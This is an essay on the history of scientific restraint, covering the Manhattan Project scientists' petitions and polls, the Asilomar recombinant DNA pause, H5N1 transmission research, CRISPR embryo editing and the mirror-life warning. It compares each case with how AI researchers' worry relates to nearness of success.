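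Around the beginning of 1945, Robert Wilson, who headed the Research Division at Los Alamos, put up notices for a meeting on how "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb, would affect civilisation. Attendees later disagreed about the date and the size of the audience. By Wilson's account, Oppenheimer discouraged the meeting but came anyway. Oppenheimer argued that the nations about to found the United Nations needed to know that the bomb existed, so the laboratory should finish it before the war ended. This persuaded Wilson, and he went back to work.

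Oppenheimer had turned a worry about the bomb into a reason to build it faster. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson describes him as unwilling to discuss the moral side of the work. Wilson later regretted not leaving when Germany surrendered.

### Chicago in June and July 1945

The project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and helped design the larger ones that made plutonium for bombs. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) explains that after Compton told the Chicago staff, the physicist James Franck formed a committee to study the bomb's use. Physics Today's *James Franck science and conscience* suggests that Franck's work on German chemical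 weapons in the First World War may have made him more alert to the ethical questions.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), delivered on 11 June, said that everyone familiar with the work lived with a vision of "sudden destruction" in American cities. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

The Franck Report argued that the government should hesitate to use the bomb whether or not countries could agree to control atomic weapons. If they could, a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust they needed. If they could not, an early attack would start an arms race sooner, before the United States had used its lead to build up a stockpile. In the second case, Franck's committee assumed that other countries would move slowly until they had proof that a bomb worked. Soviet spies had already reported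 on the project, so waiting would have gained less time than the committee hoped. But its forecast that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start was good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

Five days later, the Manhattan Project's scientific advisory panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, recommended using the bomb. Its *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) cites an obligation to help "save American lives in the Japanese war".

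In July, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels organised a secret ballot in Chicago. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
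| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 13 percent of the scientists polled wanted to rule out military use, but 72 percent wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender first. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a base. Compton sided with that option and still thought the bomb should be used. The ballot measured what scientists wanted done with the bomb, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

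Meanwhile, Szilard was gathering signatures for a petition asking the president to rule out using atomic bombs at that stage of the war. According to Szilard, in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people signed this first version, and he softened it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. It asks the president not to use the bomb unless the United States has published its surrender terms and Japan has refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it.

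The signers included Eugene Wigner, who had led the design of the plutonium reactors, but at least a dozen worked in biology or health, so the petition came partly from people who studied the effects of radiation and not only from those who had made the bomb possible. It went through army channels, and President Truman probably never saw it. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", apparently with retaliation in mind.

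### Why Chicago protested and Los Alamos did not

| Episode | Time relative to Trinity | Who worried | What set it off | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy campaign | 6 years before | Szilard and a few friends | Fission and the threat from Hitler | It failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940 |
| Ignition of the air | 3 years before | Theorists and their managers | Teller's question | Calculations removed most of the worry |
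| Rotblat's departure | 7 months before | Rotblat | Germany had no bomb | He moved into medical physics |
| Wilson's meeting | About 6 months before | Some Los Alamos staff | The coming defeat of Germany | Work continued |
| Franck Report | 5 weeks before | Seven Chicago scientists | Plans to bomb Japan | The government rejected its advice |
| Final petition | 1 day after | 70 Chicago staff | The bomb's expected use | The bombing went ahead |

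The protests became more frequent and drew more people as Trinity approached, which fits the claim that worry rises near a goal. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the original reason for the work disappeared in the same months. Suppose a physicist in 1942 thinks that a German monopoly on the bomb would be ten times as bad as the arms race an American bomb would start. If an American bomb would fully prevent that harm, she should help build it as long as she thinks Germany has more than a 10 percent chance of success. Once that chance is zero, she should want to stop, even if her fear of an arms race has not changed.

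Both Chicago documents support this explanation. Szilard's petition says the signers feel impelled to speak because Germany's defeat has removed the danger of an atomic attack. Franck and colleagues call fear of a German bomb the compelling reason for building one so quickly. But Germany's defeat can't explain everything, because Los Alamos had plenty of refugees from Hitler too and produced no similar petition. And Franck's committee formed almost a month after the surrender, right after Compton brought news of the plan to bomb Japan.

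Comparing the two laboratories helps separate the effect of being close to the test in time from the effect of working directly on the bomb. In July 1945 both were equally close to the test, but Los Alamos was building the bomb and Chicago had largely finished its part. If closeness in time were enough to cause protest, both should have protested, and if working directly on the bomb made protest more likely, Los Alamos should have protested more.

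Having time to think is a better explanation, since staff at both sites organised when their main work was finished or nearly finished. Chicago's staff were already planning for the post-war world in 1944, when their main task was nearly complete. At Los Alamos, a serious problem with plutonium forced a change of bomb design that summer, and the staff worked frantically until the test. They formed a political association at the end of August 1945, within weeks of finishing. Hiroshima had been bombed by then, so free time may not be the only reason Los Alamos changed.

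Scientists at Los Alamos who stayed silent could still be deeply worried, and could even support using the bomb. Szilard sent copies of his petition there and to the Oak Ridge laboratory with a letter dated 4 July. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter*, argues that scientists who kept quiet would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who opposed circulating the petition, and then declined to circulate it. He wrote to Szilard, "I have no hope of clearing my conscience," and suggested that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

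Los Alamos had no poll like the one Daniels held in Chicago, so nobody knows whether opinion there was different or only less visible. Chicago also had Szilard, who was willing to act before anyone else did. In the threshold model of protest, one such person can account for a large difference in how much two groups with similar views protest.

The bomb's approaching completion did affect when Szilard acted. When the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos, he guessed that a test was close and drafted the petition. He had been afraid for more than ten years by then, but he had little time left to influence the decision.

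### "Technically sweet"

In April 1954 Oppenheimer told the government board deciding whether to take away his security clearance that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He was explaining his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, though writers often quote the remark as a confession about Los Alamos. Hinton echoed it in his conversation with Bostrom in 2015.

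In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members had moral objections, and the existing design also looked unlikely to work. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the programme. His resistance weakened as success came nearer, which is the opposite of the pattern claimed for AI researchers.

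Oppenheimer had reason to stress the technical side in 1954, since his accusers treated his earlier opposition as a sign of disloyalty. His explanation is still believable because it matches older and independent evidence. In November 1945 he had told his Los Alamos colleagues that building the atomic bomb was an "organic necessity" for scientists, and Rotblat heard curiosity more often than any other reason for staying. But the explanation doesn't fit everyone, since Szilard, Franck and Wilson were all arguing before Trinity about what to do with the bomb.

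### The scientists' movement after the war

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak in public. Wilson helped found the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which called for international control of atomic energy (Manhattan Project Voices, *Robert R. Wilson*). Groups from several sites joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement made up mostly of former Manhattan Project workers. Oppenheimer (1945) told the Los Alamos association that the "common bond with other men everywhere" was more profound even than democracy.

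The movement helped defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and a 1946 law put a civilian commission in charge. The movement did not achieve its larger aim of international control, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it. Many scientists returned to universities, while others stayed in weapons work or came back to it. Rotblat turned to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament.

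Physicists could influence atomic policy most easily after the bomb existed, when the public knew about it and politicians needed advice. By then the decision to use it had already been made. Szilard had seen this problem in 1935, when he wrote that precautions would seem premature until it was too late to take any.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A single government controlled the Manhattan Project. Once Germany had surrendered, no rival was close to building a bomb, so the United States could have delayed using its own without losing its lead. An AI company that waits may lose its lead to a competitor, so its reluctance to stop is harder to interpret. Its researchers can also take their skills to a rival or start a new company, which Rotblat could not do.

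Most of the physicists' fears were about what governments would do with a weapon that worked as intended, while many AI researchers fear systems that don't do what their makers intended. The worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was closer to the AI researchers' fear, but physicists could calculate the energy gained and lost and compare them, whereas AI researchers have no equation that gives a safety factor for a new model.

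Military secrecy hid the physicists' opinions from the public and often from their colleagues, so the lack of public protest before August 1945 is almost no evidence that they were calm. AI researchers also face confidentiality rules, but they can publish essays, sign open letters and resign in public, so their silence is slightly stronger evidence of calm.

The Trinity test also gave the physicists a clear moment of success. Some of Rotblat's colleagues could put off the moral debate until after the test because they knew the test was coming. AI systems improve gradually, and researchers disagree about what would count as reaching the goal. If they wait until AGI works before debating its use, they may never agree on when to begin.

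## Biologists facing recombinant DNA, gene editing and mirror life

The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg read Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs while looking for a precedent for halting research. He found none that fitted his own case, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain genetic experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Biologists have since faced similar decisions about influenza viruses, human embryos and organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They became worried at very different distances from success, so these cases help test whether worry depends on how close the goal is.

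### Berg's postponed experiment

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Berg's laboratory planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, the graduate student working on the project, was already uneasy about genetic engineering. As Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she took it on partly because she thought putting DNA into a bacterium was still a long way from changing people's genes.

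That June, Mertz told a summer course that her laboratory was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering". Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object. He feared the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

Berg at first saw no real danger. He consulted other scientists, realised he could not be certain his staff were safe, and postponed the experiment that autumn. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that biochemists who had moved into this field tended to think of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions. Berg became worried because of a call from someone in a neighbouring speciality rather than through his own close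 work on the experiment.

Mertz gave up more than Berg did. In 1972 she helped discover a much easier way to join DNA, which might have made her the first person to clone a gene. She destroyed her hybrid molecules and left the field because she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people". Less than a year later, in March 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, cloned genes using genetic material that seemed less dangerous. Mertz lost the credit, and her decision probably delayed the technology by only a few months.

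In January 1973 Berg held a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. The roughly 100 scientists there found no evidence that any known virus from their laboratories had caused human cancer. Andrew Lewis, one of the most cautious virologists, recalled feeling less concerned afterwards. Then in June Boyer described the new cloning method at another meeting, and someone exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger.

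Berg said the simpler method "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began telephoning him for materials, and he found that some had not thought at all about the risks of what they planned. Worry therefore grew most after the method worked, when many more people could use it. This is consistent with worry rising as a goal gets closer, but Berg was alarmed by how many people had reached the goal and how little some of them had thought about the risks.

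### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other involved genes from animal viruses. The signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists were dismayed but that everyone observed the moratorium.

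In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. On the third evening a group of lawyers explained how scientists could be liable for an accident. The organisers then stayed up most of the night writing a proposal that set stricter precautions for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The participants approved it the next day, with four or five voting against.

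That vote makes them look more united than they were. They voted by show of hands as lunch approached, and Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg also voted no. They had warned that regulation of risks that nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

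The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. For some experiments, they required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money.

### How experience reduced the fear

In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which he never published. He wrote that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm, and that the past four years had "strikingly altered our assessment". The NIH began relaxing its rules around the end of that year. In January 1980 it eased them again for many experiments with a standard strain of bacteria, which about 80 percent of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

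A clean record of 250 studies is only partly reassuring. If each study had a 1.2 percent chance of causing noticeable harm, all 250 would be harmless about 5 percent of the time (0.988²⁵⁰), so the record made a risk that high unlikely. But if the risk was one in a thousand per study, there was a 78 percent chance of seeing no harm in 250 studies, and a thousand more would cause about one accident on average.

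In 1977, though, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut infection. By 1995 Berg and Singer could point to millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. They wrote that most scientists now agreed with those who had seen no risk from the start.

A safe record is more reassuring in some fields than in others. Recombinant DNA experiments had broadly the same suspected dangers in 1978 as in 1974, so biologists could use the earlier results to judge the later risks. AI researchers can infer less from a hundred harmless models about the next one if it is much more capable.

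### Watson's regret and the questions left out

Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Watson thought scientists had no basis for setting rules if they could not measure the risk, while Berg thought the same uncertainty was a reason to be careful. Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in much the same way about fission in 1939.

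By 1977 Watson was calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" and comparing it to the rush to build fallout shelters. In 1978 he wrote a piece called *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. As far as anyone can tell, he was right that the danger was exaggerated, but the biologists could not have known this in 1974, and their pause lasted only seven months.

The political fight that followed lasted longer. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium in 1976. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. Berg told a senator in 1977 that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous", though he later took pride in it. A scientist who had watched this might well have hesitated to warn about the next risk.

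Other critics thought the scientists' concerns were too narrow. During the meeting, the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) reports a similar complaint from the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the public's wider concerns.

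Berg and Singer reply that the organisers left out ethics on purpose, because they had little time and thought it premature to discuss uses of genetic engineering that were speculative and "certainly not imminent". This is a clear example of scientists leaving a subject off the agenda because it seemed far off.

The meeting also avoided discussing biological weapons and money. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg was horrified when he found out. Cobb thinks the other participants would have seen self-regulation as a way of getting rich if they had known about the application.

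### Influenza research and an alarm after the result

Deliberate misuse became a central worry in the next case. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result. At the time, more than half of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died.

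Fouchier told the journal Science that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He still defended the work, because it showed that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat and might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in nature. The strongest objections came from other scientists and biosecurity experts. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details, fearing that someone might repeat the work to cause harm. In March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers, which then appeared in full.

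In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers agreed to pause work on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and the precautions they took. Joining the pause is therefore poor evidence that they had become afraid of their own work, since they may have stopped mainly because other people were afraid.

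The second pause followed accidents in American government laboratories. In the summer of 2014 officials disclosed that staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, that a harmless flu sample had been contaminated with H5N1, and that forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storage room. In October the government suspended funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It lifted the suspension in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such projects.

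None of these accidents involved the ferret experiments, but they weakened the assurance that good laboratories don't make mistakes. The two sides still didn't agree on how to measure the danger. In a 2014 article in the journal mBio, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such work had between a 0.01 and a 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year, or one pandemic for every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work. Fouchier replied in the same journal that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years.

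The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the general record of accidents in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier counted the extra precautions in his own laboratory, including staff vaccination. Multiplying several small probabilities gives a tiny overall risk, but the calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A careless manager or a false belief about the virus could make several fail at once. Unlike the biologists of 1978, neither side could settle the matter by doing more experiments and waiting to see what happened.

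### Human embryos and a warning that failed

Editing embryos raised the ethical questions that the organisers of Asilomar had set aside. A change to an embryo's genes can pass to the child's descendants. In 1995, before anyone had a practical way to make such changes, Berg and Singer wrote that nobody should even consider them without clear medical value and complete assurance of safety.

In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Doudna later described a nightmare in which Adolf Hitler asked her to explain the technique. In January 2015 she gathered a small group in California, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. In March they published an article in Science strongly discouraging anyone from using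 the method to make genetically altered babies. A week earlier, another group had called in Nature for scientists to stop editing human embryos, even in the laboratory.

*Trust in Science*, an article on the ban, notes that this closely followed the pattern of the 1970s. Scientists talked informally, published a call for restraint and then held a larger conference. That conference, in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until safety questions had been resolved and society broadly agreed, but it had no power to enforce this.

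In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors had established ways to prevent him from passing it on at conception, so the editing put the girls at risk without medical need. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019.

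Several American scientists later said they had known of He Jiankui's plans and tried privately to dissuade him. He also knew the ethical debate, having attended meetings on it and published his own list of ethical principles. Warnings from the inventors of CRISPR couldn't stop him, because he needed neither their permission nor their help.

In March 2019 Charpentier, Berg and 16 others proposed in Nature that countries adopt a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. Doudna did not sign and said she preferred strict regulation. Both inventors opposed what had happened in Shenzhen but disagreed about how to prevent such births.

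Embryo editing has also become more attractive to investors. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a San Francisco start-up called Preventive had raised $30 million to study whether it could be made safe. Earlier that year, three organisations in cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium.

### Giving up mirror life at a distance

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Organisms on Earth consistently use one form of each, such as right-handed DNA. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. No whole mirror cell exists yet, as the National Academies note in *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

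*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned against building mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors feared that such bacteria could escape many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences often work by recognising the shapes of molecules. Natural predators might also fail to control the bacteria.

Some of the authors had spent years working towards this goal, according to two of them in Think Global Health. The two expected that scientists could reach it in 10 to 30 years. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped. Mark Davis, an immunologist who signed the warning, told Stanford University (2024) that the possibility was "far in the future" and that thinking about it now could prevent it completely.

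Kate Adamala abandoned her goal of creating a mirror cell when it was still at least a decade away, which is strong evidence against the idea that researchers become alarmed only when success is close. By contrast, AI researchers' median risk estimate stayed flat in 2023, when high-level machine intelligence seemed about as distant.

Progress toward mirror cells may still have played a part. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) refers to significant recent advances, and immunologists and ecologists would have been less interested in an organism that nobody could ever build. The goal had to seem possible, but it did not have to seem near. Most of the 38 had not been trying to make mirror cells, so their agreement is weaker evidence about makers than the change of mind by the few who had. As in Berg's case, people with other expertise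 helped the makers see a danger they had missed.

The warning has held up fairly well. In February 2025, 300 people met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and some of them issued a statement rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Nature later that year that almost everyone thought creating it was "a very, very bad idea". Ireland (2026) quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* and adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than people might think.

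Researchers disagree mainly about where to stop. Rules that covered only finished cells might come too late, while a ban on every kind of mirror molecule would also block useful medicines. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want a ban and others heavy restrictions. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the United States to start work early on laws and treaties, because these take years, and advise against relying on defences after the fact. In November, Nield (2026) described a possible way to detect mirror organisms in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*. Detection could help with enforcement but would not make an escaped organism harmless.

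### What went with restraint

| Case | When worry appeared | Who worried first | What set it off | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Shortly before the first cloning, with a peak just after it | Pollack, then Mertz and Berg | A planned experiment, then an easy method | A seven-month pause, then rules that the NIH relaxed |
| Influenza transmission | Mainly after the result | Other scientists and biosecurity experts | The ferret experiments, then unrelated accidents | Two pauses, and a dispute that continues |
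| Embryo editing | About three years after the method and three before the first births | Inventors of the method and other biologists | CRISPR's ease of use | One scientist went ahead, and a court jailed him |
| Mirror life | At least ten years before success | Biologists from several fields, including some makers | An analysis of the danger | Some makers gave up the goal |

Four cases can't prove what makes restraint work, but they suggest some conditions that help, such as a small number of laboratories. If each laboratory independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking an agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one of n laboratories does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 10 laboratories and 95 percent for 300. The biologists of 1974 mostly knew one another and depended on a few funders. By 2018 so many people could use CRISPR that near-unanimous disapproval was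 not enough to ensure restraint.

Restraint is also easier when researchers have another way to reach their goal. Cohen and Boyer could study genes without using tumour viruses, and chemists can make mirror medicines without a mirror cell. But He Jiankui, who wanted to be first, edited the twins' genes even though their father had safer options.

Commercial pressure was weak when biologists agreed to the 1974 pause and when they issued the mirror-life warning. In recombinant DNA research, it grew quickly after Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and Yi reports that scientists at Boyer's university broke the new safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized. Mirror-life researchers were still far from success and had no product to lose, which made it easier for them to act on their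 worry.

An agreed test of danger also helped. The recombinant DNA researchers could accept strict rules because they expected the rules to be relaxed as evidence came in, which happened. Influenza researchers had no such test, so neither pause settled the argument. Mirror life is an exception, because the surest test would require making the organism, and its critics agreed on the basis of existing immunology and ecology instead.

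Only the first of these conditions fully holds for frontier AI. A few companies train the most capable models, but they are under intense commercial pressure, have no cheap substitute for general capability, and disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe. The leading laboratories ignored the pause letter of March 2023, whereas molecular biologists all complied with the 1974 letter from eleven of their colleagues.
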